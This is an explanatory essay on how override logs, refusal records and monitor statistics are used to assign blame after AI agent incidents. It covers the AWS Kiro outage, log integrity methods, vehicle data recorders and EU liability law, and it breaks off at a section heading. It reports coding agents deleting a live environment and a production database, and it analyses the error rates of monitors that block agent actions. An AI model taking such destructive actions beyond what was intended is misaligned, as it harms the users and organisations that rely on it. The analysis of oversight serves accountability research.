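# Using override logs and refusal records to assign blame after AI incidents

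## What the records show and why they are used to assign blame

Override logs and refusal records show how an AI system and the people working with it handled actions or requests that might have been dangerous. An override log lists each time a person went ahead despite a warning, with the time, the person, the warning and the outcome. A refusal record shows that an AI system declined a request, and on what grounds. Both matter more as AI agents spread. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as write text. They edit files, run commands and change live computer systems, often faster than anyone can follow.

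Much of this record-keeping is for routine purposes. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code can export a log of its activity, suggests using the log to study tool usage, error patterns and cost. After an accident, the same entries interest managers, insurers and lawyers because they show who had the last chance to stop the harm, and when. An entry written before anyone knew the outcome is also better evidence than a memory. But the entries draw attention to the last person involved. The manager who granted the permissions, or the designer who left out an undo function, made that choice months earlier and may not appear in the log.

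Three parties can be at fault in such a case: the developer (the firm that makes the AI system), the deployer (the organisation that puts it into use) and the user (the person operating it). The case may also involve a monitor, which is a program, often another AI model, that checks the system's actions or messages and can flag or block them.

### The five kinds of entry

| Entry | What it records | Who or what creates it | What it leaves out |
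|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A monitor's judgment that something may be dangerous | The monitor, at a threshold that the developer or deployer chose | Whether anyone saw the flag, and how often the monitor flags harmless things |
| Block | A monitor's decision to stop an action before it happens | The monitor, under a rule from the developer or deployer | Whether the action would have done harm |
| Refusal | An AI system's decision to decline a request, with the ground | The AI model, or a filter around it | What the person wanted the answer for, and whether they got it elsewhere |
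| Approval | A yes to an approval prompt, a request to allow an action whether or not it looks dangerous | The user, or a stored setting that answers for the user | Whether anyone read the prompt |
| Override | A decision to go ahead against a warning, block or machine recommendation | The user | What the person saw, knew and believed |

Approvals are the easiest records to misread. For each permission decision, Anthropic's log gives the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and its source. The source can be a person, a configuration setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically), so an "accept" doesn't prove that a person looked at anything. These fields also don't show the text on the screen or whether the prompt carried a warning, so a routine approval and an override look the same in them.

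Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it in-house. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security* (August 2026 version), the tool by default asks before it runs any command, but users can put commands on a trusted list. Kiro then compares only the start of each new command with the list. A user who trusts "npm *" (npm is a common tool for installing code packages) has therefore approved every command that begins that way, including whatever the agent chains onto it. The log may then show permission for a command that did not exist when the user gave permission.

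The developer or the deployer usually decides which fields the log will have, and either may later have a stake in who is blamed.

### Cause, blame and liability

Saying someone was responsible for an accident can mean that they caused it, that they deserve moral blame for it, or that they are legally liable for it.

In the plainest sense, an act or omission causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Almost every accident has many causes by that measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters from Chernobyl to the space shuttle Challenger and argues that accidents come from a combination of contributing factors, often without a single root cause. Sometimes a system fails even though every component works as designed. A log is good evidence about causes because it shows the order of events, but it doesn't record causes such as a staffing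 cut or a rushed launch.

Moral blame depends on whether the person who caused the harm knew, or should have known, that it was likely, and whether they had a fair chance to act otherwise. For example, someone who causes harm by pressing a mislabelled button does not deserve blame for it.

Legal liability determines who must pay or face punishment under the law, and it can differ from blame. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* sets out the two most important rules. Under negligence, a party is liable for failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care.

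In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The case shows how cause, blame and liability can differ. The car's software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the system and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show. Both failures were causes. How much blame the driver deserves depends on what we can fairly expect of someone who spends hours watching a machine that is nearly always right. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

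### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after its engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required for such a change. A senior AWS employee spoke of at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent work without intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

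In a public rebuttal, Amazon wrote that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and that no customer had inquired about it. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a shorter version, "user error, not AI error", and Amazon's remark that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon.

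Both sides largely agree about what happened in December but disagree about how to interpret it. They accept that there was an outage, that Kiro was involved, that the engineer had more access than intended, and that AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) only afterwards. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not contest the account of the deletion.

Amazon argues that the permissions show the AI was incidental, since anyone or anything working under that role could have done the damage. That is true, but the case against the agent depends on how likely it was to do the damage. An engineer with too much access may never think of repairing a live system by destroying it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Narrower permissions can work for some jobs. *How We Learned to Trust an AI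 Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes a Kiro team whose agent investigates faults in live systems with read-only access to AWS accounts, while an engineer decides what to do about them.

The new peer review requirement can also be read in two ways. Amazon presents it as the normal practice of a company that learns from small events, while The Decoder sees it as in tension with a verdict of simple user error. The Decoder's reading is stronger, up to a point. If a second reviewer could have stopped the deletion, then the lack of one was among the causes, and the organisation was responsible for that lack. This does not show that Kiro was defective.

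Amazon's explanation of "user error" shifts the fault from Kiro, a product it sells by subscription, to its own staff. Engadget reports that the leadership had given those staff a target of 80 percent weekly use of the tool. Amazon was also Kiro's developer and deployer. A deployer ordinarily decides what an engineer's account may do, and Amazon has not said who set up the faulty role. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), by the cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn, draws the harshest conclusion, that the company sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect its AI product. That is an interpretation of Amazon's motive, and Quinn offers no new evidence about the outage.

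An approval log from that day would help more than any of these arguments. Permissions determine what an account can do, while approval prompts determine whether anyone is asked first. Amazon told CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro requests authorization by default and that users configure which actions it can take, but a default can be changed. A single line of the log could show whether Kiro asked and the engineer said yes, or whether someone had turned the prompt off, but Amazon's statements don't include one.

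The argument resumed in March 2026 over a series of outages on Amazon's retail site. An internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers both that report and the company's denials. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company again blamed user error, but this time it also admitted an organisational cause, saying in the same sentence that "our systems allowed" the error to spread further than it should have.

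### The moral crumple zone

Quinn's complaint fits an older idea, the "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system despite having only limited control over it. The term comes from cars, whose front end crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

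Elish's first example contains an override in the strict sense. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators, facing many alarms at once, believed there was too much water and switched off the auxiliary pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

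Elish grants that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to ending the explanation there. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known of trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error. An override log from that control room would have accurately recorded that the pumps started automatically and were shut off by hand, and a reader who had only that log would have drawn the same conclusion.

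Kroll and colleagues see the same thing wherever an organisation adds a "human in the loop", a person who must check or approve what a machine does. When a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient must not take, people blame the nurse who failed to catch the error. Htin describes a worse position for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

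But a moral crumple zone exists only where the operator had little control, so applying the term to someone assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much control they had. An engineer who understands a sound warning, can stop without serious consequences and goes ahead anyway should answer for the result, and it would be odd to excuse them because a machine acted earlier in the chain of events. Without records, it is hard to tell reckless operators from careful ones after an accident, and an operator who heeded every warning has no way to prove it.

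The June 2026 version of Kiro's *Security considerations* shows what a knowing override might look like. It explains that one command makes the agent stop asking for confirmation, and tells users never to enter it on production systems. It warns that a request to "clean up old files", for example, might delete important configuration files. Someone who has read this, enters the command on a live system and loses data that way has knowingly taken a risk. The page also tells users, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro". That claim is much broader. A warning about one danger does not alert users to every fault the product may have, and a developer cannot determine its own liability by declaring users responsible.

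People sometimes accept the blame. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live system as safe to delete and erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end, he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the loss. His self-criticism is persuasive because he made those choices himself. But Nolan mentions no warning that he read and dismissed, so his lapse was not a knowing override and is easier to forgive.

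### An invented case

In an invented case, a company's coding agent tries to delete a customer database, and a monitor blocks it. An engineer, answering their 61st prompt that day, overrides the block after four seconds, and the agent deletes the database. The company, as deployer, had given the agent broad permissions, and the agent's developer offered no way to undo a deletion. The loss is $50,000.

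The override log would show the block, the engineer's name, the two times and the outcome. An investigator could find the other sixty prompts by counting entries, and the permissions by checking the access settings. The missing undo function is a fact about the product, so no log would record it. No log would record what the engineer took in during those four seconds either, though that matters most for blame.

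The engineer, the company and the developer all contributed to the loss. The company would have kept or recovered its data if the engineer had not overridden the monitor, if the company had granted narrower permissions, or if the developer had provided an undo function. Blame is harder to assign. Four seconds may be enough to read a short warning but is hardly enough to check it, and after sixty prompts, saying yes can become a habit. The engineer's position resembles those Elish describes. But the monitor was right, and the database would have stayed safe if the engineer had done nothing. A court that applies comparative fault, a rule that divides responsibility for one harm into percentages, would not have to hold one party liable for the whole $50,000.

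## Checking that the record is genuine and complete

The engineer in the invented case overrode the block after four seconds, at the 61st prompt of the day. Both figures come from a log, and both could be wrong. If a server stamped the block and a laptop stamped the override, and the server's clock ran three seconds fast, the engineer really had seven seconds. An investigator should therefore test the log before drawing conclusions from it, in roughly this order:

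1. **Preserve the logs.** Suspend automatic deletion, copy the files without altering the originals, and write down who made the copy and when. Copy the settings too. The permissions, the list of trusted commands and the monitor's threshold (the score above which it flags or blocks) may all change within days of an accident.
2. **Fix the clock.** Find out which machine stamped each entry and how far its clock was off. Put everything on one timeline, and keep the original times next to the corrected ones.
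3. **Match every attempt to an outcome.** Each attempted action should end in exactly one result. An attempt with no result needs an explanation, and so does a result with no attempt. Where entries carry sequence numbers, as in Claude Code's log, look for missing numbers.
4. **Compare with independent records.** The database may keep its own log of deletions, and the cloud provider's log may show which account sent the command. Someone who could edit the override log could not necessarily edit those.
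5. **List the gaps.** For each one, note who controlled the missing record and whether that party lost it, withheld it or never made it, because the law treats these differently.

### The fields a fair judgment needs

A log can be genuine and still too thin to judge anyone by. Besides the name, the time and the decision, an investigator needs the following:

| Field | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
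| Warning text | Whether the person could learn from the screen what might go wrong. "Allow this command?" gives no hint of a customer database |
| Display time | How long the person had. The monitor may have produced the block well before the warning appeared |
| Other prompts that day | How often the system interrupted the person, and how many of those interruptions concerned harmless actions |
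| Monitor's score and threshold | Whether the monitor rated the action as very dangerous or only just over the line |
| Options offered | Whether the person could pause, ask a colleague or narrow the action, or had to choose between yes and no |
| Software version | Which model and monitor were running, so that a later test uses the same ones |

A monitor score of 0.97 out of 1 for the deletion would make the engineer look reckless only if the screen showed that score. Otherwise, the score is evidence about the monitor, and perhaps about the people who decided what the warning would display.

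### Hash chains, Merkle trees and receipts

In the invented case, the company keeps the log and could change four seconds to forty. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, though it can't prevent it. The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two different texts with the same hash under SHA-256, a common standard.

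In a hash chain, the system hashes the first log entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on, so each hash depends on every earlier entry. If someone later edits entry 20, its hash and all later hashes change. An auditor who recalculates the chain will see that it stops matching the stored hashes at entry 20.

This works only if the company can't also replace the stored hashes. Anyone who controls the whole log can edit entry 20, recalculate the hashes from there on, and produce a valid chain. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If entry 61, the override in this example, is removed, the first sixty entries still form a valid chain. The remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash as the log grows. Each hash commits the company to all the entries so far without revealing them.

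Checking one entry against the end of a chain means going through every later entry, which is slow and may expose other people's data. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Take a log with eight entries:

1. The system hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It hashes these in pairs to get four, then hashes the four in pairs to get two.
3. It hashes the last two together to get a single hash, the root, and gives the root to an outsider.
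4. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the company hands over the entry and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one for entries 1 and 2 together, and the one for entries 5 to 8 together.
5. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with those three hashes in turn. If the final value equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the company computed the root.

The proof stays short as the log grows. For a million entries it takes about twenty hashes.

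Signed receipts rely on an outside service to confirm that an entry existed. The company's system signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits that exact text. The system then sends the signed entry to the service, which adds it to a log that entries can't be removed from and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the entry. If the company later deletes its copy, the service's log still shows that the entry existed.

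A receipt can't show what happened to an entry before it reached the service. A company that registers its entries at midnight has nine hours to rewrite the record of an accident that happened at three in the afternoon. These methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was registered, but not that the entry is true.

### A draft standard for refusals

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies these tools to AI systems that decline to produce content. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general design for signed statements and receipts. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Kamimura wrote it in response to a January 2026 incident in which, by Kamimura's account, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider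 claimed that moderation was working. Outsiders had no way to check whether the system had refused anything.

Under the draft, the AI system records an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It then records one outcome, which is an output, a refusal or an error, and which carries the identifier of the attempt. An error means that the system failed, so it does not count as a decision to refuse. Since every attempt must have exactly one outcome, the totals have to satisfy a simple equation:

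attempts = outputs + refusals + errors

Suppose an image generator's log for one day holds 1,000 attempts, 930 outputs, 52 refusals and 15 errors. The outcomes add up to 997, three fewer than the attempts. Matching the identifiers shows that four attempts have no outcome and one refusal refers to an attempt that is not in the log. Three of the four open attempts arrived seconds before the export and may still have been in progress. The fourth is hours old, so either the logging failed or someone removed the outcome. The stray refusal could also come from a logging fault, or it could be a fabrication that makes the provider look stricter than it was. An auditor has to compare identifiers as well as totals, because four stray refusals would have made the totals match despite the four missing outcomes.

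A perfect match doesn't prove that the record is complete. Someone who deletes an attempt together with its output leaves the equation intact, and only an outside record, such as the receipt service's log, can expose the deletion. The method can't detect an attempt that the system never recorded. Kamimura acknowledges this, writing that the scheme offers "not cryptographic proof that no unlogged generation occurred", and the October 2026 version drops an earlier statement that recording attempts first "prevents" selective logging. This is the most important limit for assigning blame, because a provider could present thousands of genuine, signed refusals while harmful requests went through another channel that kept no log.

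The draft also leaves out much of what bears on human fault. It allows the system to store a hash of the prompt but never the prompt itself, which protects privacy and keeps harmful material out of the log. An investigator who obtains the prompt elsewhere can check it against the hash. Refusal entries have an optional yes-or-no field called "human-override", which records only whether a human reviewer took part, not who the reviewer was or what they saw. Output entries have no such standard field, even though a reviewer who overruled a refusal and released the image would presumably create an output entry.

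The document is an individual submission to the IETF and has no formal standing as a standard. It expires in April 2027 and can be replaced at any time. Kamimura also has a stake in its success, because Kamimura belongs to the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which develops the wider framework and publishes a proof-of-concept implementation. Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else, and no court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a file of these records. The counting rule is still sound, and an investigator can apply it to any log that gives each attempt an identifier. Kamimura points to a separate draft for the refused actions of agents, which are closer to the case of the deleted database.

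### The recorder in automated cars

Car regulators already require a record of who was in control. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane while a driver stays available to take over. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record, 2020). Each car with such a system must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, compare to an aircraft's black box. They note that conventional crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

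Under Regulation 157 the recorder must log:

- activation of the system, and deactivation by the driver, whether with the switch or through an override (steering, or braking or accelerating while holding the wheel)
- each takeover request, with its cause, such as a planned or unplanned event, a system failure, or a driver who is unavailable, absent or unbuckled
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
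- the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system's fallback for reducing danger
- detected collisions, triggers of the crash recorder, and severe failures of the system or vehicle
- lane changes and deliberate lane crossings, in some cases only if they come shortly before another critical event

Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where relevant, the reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version, and manufacturers have to protect the data against manipulation. But when the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. According to a footnote to the regulation, 2,500 time stamps correspond to about six months of use.

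In one respect this record is better than most logs of AI agents, because it lists takeover requests and overrides separately, each with its own time. But the times are in whole seconds, so a recorded gap of four seconds between a request and a collision could be anything from just over three to just under five. The entry for a request also doesn't show whether the driver noticed the request.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules. According to the session report that accompanies its *Inventory of best ADS storage practices* (2022), the working group agreed that the recorder should monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. Liability was a possible use but not the primary goal.

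Chen and Hynd, who advised the British transport department, write that a record showing the system in control would establish that the manufacturer, or in Great Britain the authorised self-driving company, was liable rather than the person on board. That is a sensible use of the record when the system was plainly driving, but it works less well when the record shows a person in control. A driver who took the wheel one second before impact is recorded as the person in control, which is the position Elish warns about.

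Access to the data is another weak point. *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), by the international carmakers' association OICA, points out that Regulation 157 has no common rules on data availability, access and retrieval. Whether an injured person can obtain the file may therefore depend on the country.

A broader regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, would extend the recorder to fully automated vehicles, but it is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft and gave the parties six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN forum had approved the rules and that they would take effect in about a month, but that date was too early for No. 185, the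 binding version.

The one-month estimate better fits a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that this text is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and binds no country until that country writes it into its own law. The paper interprets the new framework's detailed logging requirements as meant to support findings of responsibility, so the purpose of logging has shifted somewhat since 2022. The UNECE working group on the recorder also agreed to add mandatory images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, which could show a hazard that time stamps would miss.

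### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has logging rules for a much wider range of systems, but only for those it classes as high-risk. These include AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles matter here:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after sale, and to supervise its operation.
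- **Article 19** requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless another law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for logs under the deployer's control. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

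These articles don't mention the text of a warning, the time it was on screen or the options it offered. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of those who verified the result. Even for these systems, the Act doesn't require a record of how long the verifiers looked or what else they had to check that day. A deployer could comply fully and still have no evidence of whether an approval was careful.

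The duties also don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force moved the date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028. Systems for the listed uses that are on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group unless someone puts it to a high-risk use, so the Act probably wouldn't have required a log of the AWS outage even on the original timetable.

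Six months is also short for a liability dispute. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Kamimura suggests keeping refusal records for at least two years where a regulator requires logs, and at least five where accountability matters most.

### What a missing record may imply

A missing entry doesn't prove guilt, because a full disk, a routine deletion schedule or a privacy rule can also explain it. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic information if a party should have preserved it because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. Missing data can sometimes be recovered, as when an expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could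 not find.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. The court may take more severe measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, and gross negligence is not enough. It may then presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

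Suppose the company in the invented case deletes logs after thirty days. If it deletes them before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule does not apply. If a customer's lawyer has already written and the company forgets to stop the scheduled deletion, the court can repair the damage to the customer's case. If a manager reads the letter and then deletes the record of the override, the court can infer intent and presume that the record was unfavorable to the company. But the rule doesn't cover records that never existed, which gives a cautious company a reason to log less.

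The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies strict liability to manufacturers, including developers of AI systems. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. If it fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, even without proof of intent. The defendant can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still prove the damage and, normally, the causal link, though the court presumes the link if the damage is typical of the defect.

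The directive's preamble also extends the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a high-risk system without a logging function could count as defective on that ground alone, unless the developer shows otherwise. It is less clear whether the presumption applies when a log existed but is gone, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant still has. National courts would probably have to rely on their own rules of evidence in such cases.

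A company can also hide an entry by disclosing so many records that it is hard to find. *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), by the law firm CMS, predicts that manufacturers may disclose masses of documents to avoid the presumption, and that claimants could be overwhelmed by them. Article 9 partly addresses this by letting courts require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form. For an AI log, a judge could ask for a list that pairs each attempt with its outcome and marks any gaps, instead of a raw export with a million lines.

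EU member states must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the old 1985 directive will still cover products already on the market by then. The new directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data they use for professional purposes. The company that lost its $50,000 customer database therefore could not use the presumption against the agent's developer, and would have to rely on its contract or other national law. A private person could use the presumption if the same agent had erased their family photographs.

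## Measuring what a warning was worth

Suppose the log in the invented case passes every check. The monitor was right to block the deletion, and the engineer overrode the block four seconds later. That looks bad for the engineer, but it doesn't show how often the monitor had been right before. If it had blocked harmless commands all morning, a sensible person would have had little reason to take the next block seriously.

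### Predictive value

A monitor has two error rates. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it does not flag. The person looking at a flag needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous. It depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous.

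To derive it, call the base rate b, the false alarm rate f and the miss rate m. Out of N actions, N × b are dangerous, and the monitor flags N × b × (1 − m) of them. The other N × (1 − b) are harmless, and the monitor flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

predictive value = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When danger is rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false flags than there are dangers, because there are so many harmless actions.

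Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives both error rates for the monitor in "auto mode", in which the agent works without asking the user to approve each step. A fast filter first gives a yes or no on each risky action and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the monitor checks it again, using written reasoning, and either clears or blocks it. The fast filter alone has a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. For the full system, the rates are 0.4% and 17%.

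Anthropic does not say how common dangerous actions are. Assume that the monitor checks 100,000 actions and that 1 in 2,000 is dangerous, which makes 50 dangerous actions and 99,950 harmless ones:

| | Fast filter alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 8,496 | 400 |
| All flags | about 8,540 | about 441 |
| Predictive value | 0.55% | 9.4% |

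About 1 in 183 flags from the fast filter is correct, compared with 1 in 11 blocks from the full system. The full system's second check removes about 8,100 false flags but lets through about five more dangers than the filter alone would.

The rates come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work with Claude Code. It measured misses on only 52 dangerous actions, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The measured rate may also be too low, because a dangerous action that nobody noticed could not be in the dataset.

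This uncertainty has little effect on the predictive value. Raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% only lowers the full system's predictive value from about 10% to 8%. The base rate matters far more. The full system's blocks are right 51% of the time if 1 action in 200 is dangerous, but only 1% of the time if 1 in 20,000 is. A block therefore deserves more attention at a company whose agents change live databases than at one whose agents tidy up test code, even if both use the same monitor. An investigator should also work out the predictive value for the kind of action that caused the harm, because blocks on database deletions, for example, may be right much more often than the average block.

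In auto mode, no person sees the fast filter's 8,540 flags. They go to the second check, and if it blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation so that it can look for a safer way. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The fast filter's figures show what would happen if a company showed every flag to a person. They also matter in a lawsuit, because the fact that the system flagged an action sounds much worse if nobody mentions that it also flags 8.5% of harmless actions.

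A company can rarely work out its monitor's predictive value from its own log. When someone overrides a block, the action goes ahead and the company can see whether the monitor was right, but it can't see this when everyone respects the block. To estimate the predictive value, the company can have an expert judge a random sample of blocks, without telling the expert which one preceded the accident.

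### What one override proves

How far an override supports a charge of carelessness depends on how often careful people do the same thing. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = chance that a careless reviewer overrides / chance that a careful reviewer overrides

The new odds that the reviewer was careless are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the override is not evidence either way.

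Suppose a careless reviewer approves everything, while a careful one investigates every block and always judges correctly. The careful reviewer overrides the 90.6% of the full system's blocks that are false, so the careless reviewer is 100 / 90.6, or 1.10, times as likely to override a block. If one reviewer in five is careless, a single override raises the probability that the reviewer is careless from 20% to about 22%. For the fast filter's flags, the ratio is 1.005, so an override barely changes the probability.

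The result changes if the screen showed the danger. Suppose the warning read "This deletes the live customer database, and there is no backup", and the engineer had only asked the agent to fix a typo. Careful people might override such a warning 5% of the time, by mistake or because they do want to delete the database. The ratio is then 20, and the probability of carelessness rises from 20% to 83%.

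The 5% is invented, but prescription software shows a similar contrast. When a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, the software displays an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such overrides. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and where experts later judged the overrides, between 29.4% and 100% were found appropriate. In one group of intensive care units in Boston, clinicians overrode 97.1% of alerts about patients with weak kidneys, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and 14.3% of those overrides were appropriate. The last figure is based on 21 cases, but it fits the reasoning that an override is stronger evidence about a person when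 colleagues rarely override the same warning.

At the other extreme, the trade outlet EHRIntelligence reports that clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode all 37,100 kidney alerts that called for a dose change in 2017 and 2018. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate, so some were mistakes. But because every clinician overrode every alert, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the override log can't help identify careless clinicians.

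Even a high personal override rate is weak evidence of carelessness. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* compares the 25 clinicians who overrode the most kidney alerts with all the others. The 25 overrode 95.0% of their alerts and the others 78.9%, a ratio of only 1.2, even though the study grouped clinicians by their overrides and not by how careful they were. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found 68.2% of sampled overrides appropriate among 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates for drug interaction alerts. Overriding can still be unsafe. In the kidney study, experts reviewed 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate.

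A long series of overrides can prove much more than one, depending on what the person was saying yes to. The engineer in the invented case had answered sixty prompts before the fatal one. If all sixty answers were yes, the likelihood ratio depends on the kind of prompt:

| Sixty prompts, all approved | Chance that a perfect reviewer approves all sixty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Routine approval prompts, 1 in 2,000 dangerous | 97% | 1.03 |
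| Flags from the fast filter | 72% | 1.4 |
| Blocks from the full system | 0.3% | about 370 |

Among sixty blocks from the full system, five or six should have been right, so someone who overrode them all was almost certainly not checking. Sixty routine approvals show very little, because Claude Code users accept 93% of manual prompts, according to Anthropic. The table assumes that prompts are independent, which makes the last ratio too high. If the monitor blocked the same harmless script forty times, the engineer effectively made one decision.

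An accident can show that a block was right without showing that the reviewer was careless to override it. Investigating every block would have caught this one, but careful reviewers don't necessarily investigate every block. If nothing on the screen set this one apart and nobody could have investigated them all, careful reviewers would have overridden it too. What counts as careful therefore depends on how much checking is reasonable.

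### The Hand test

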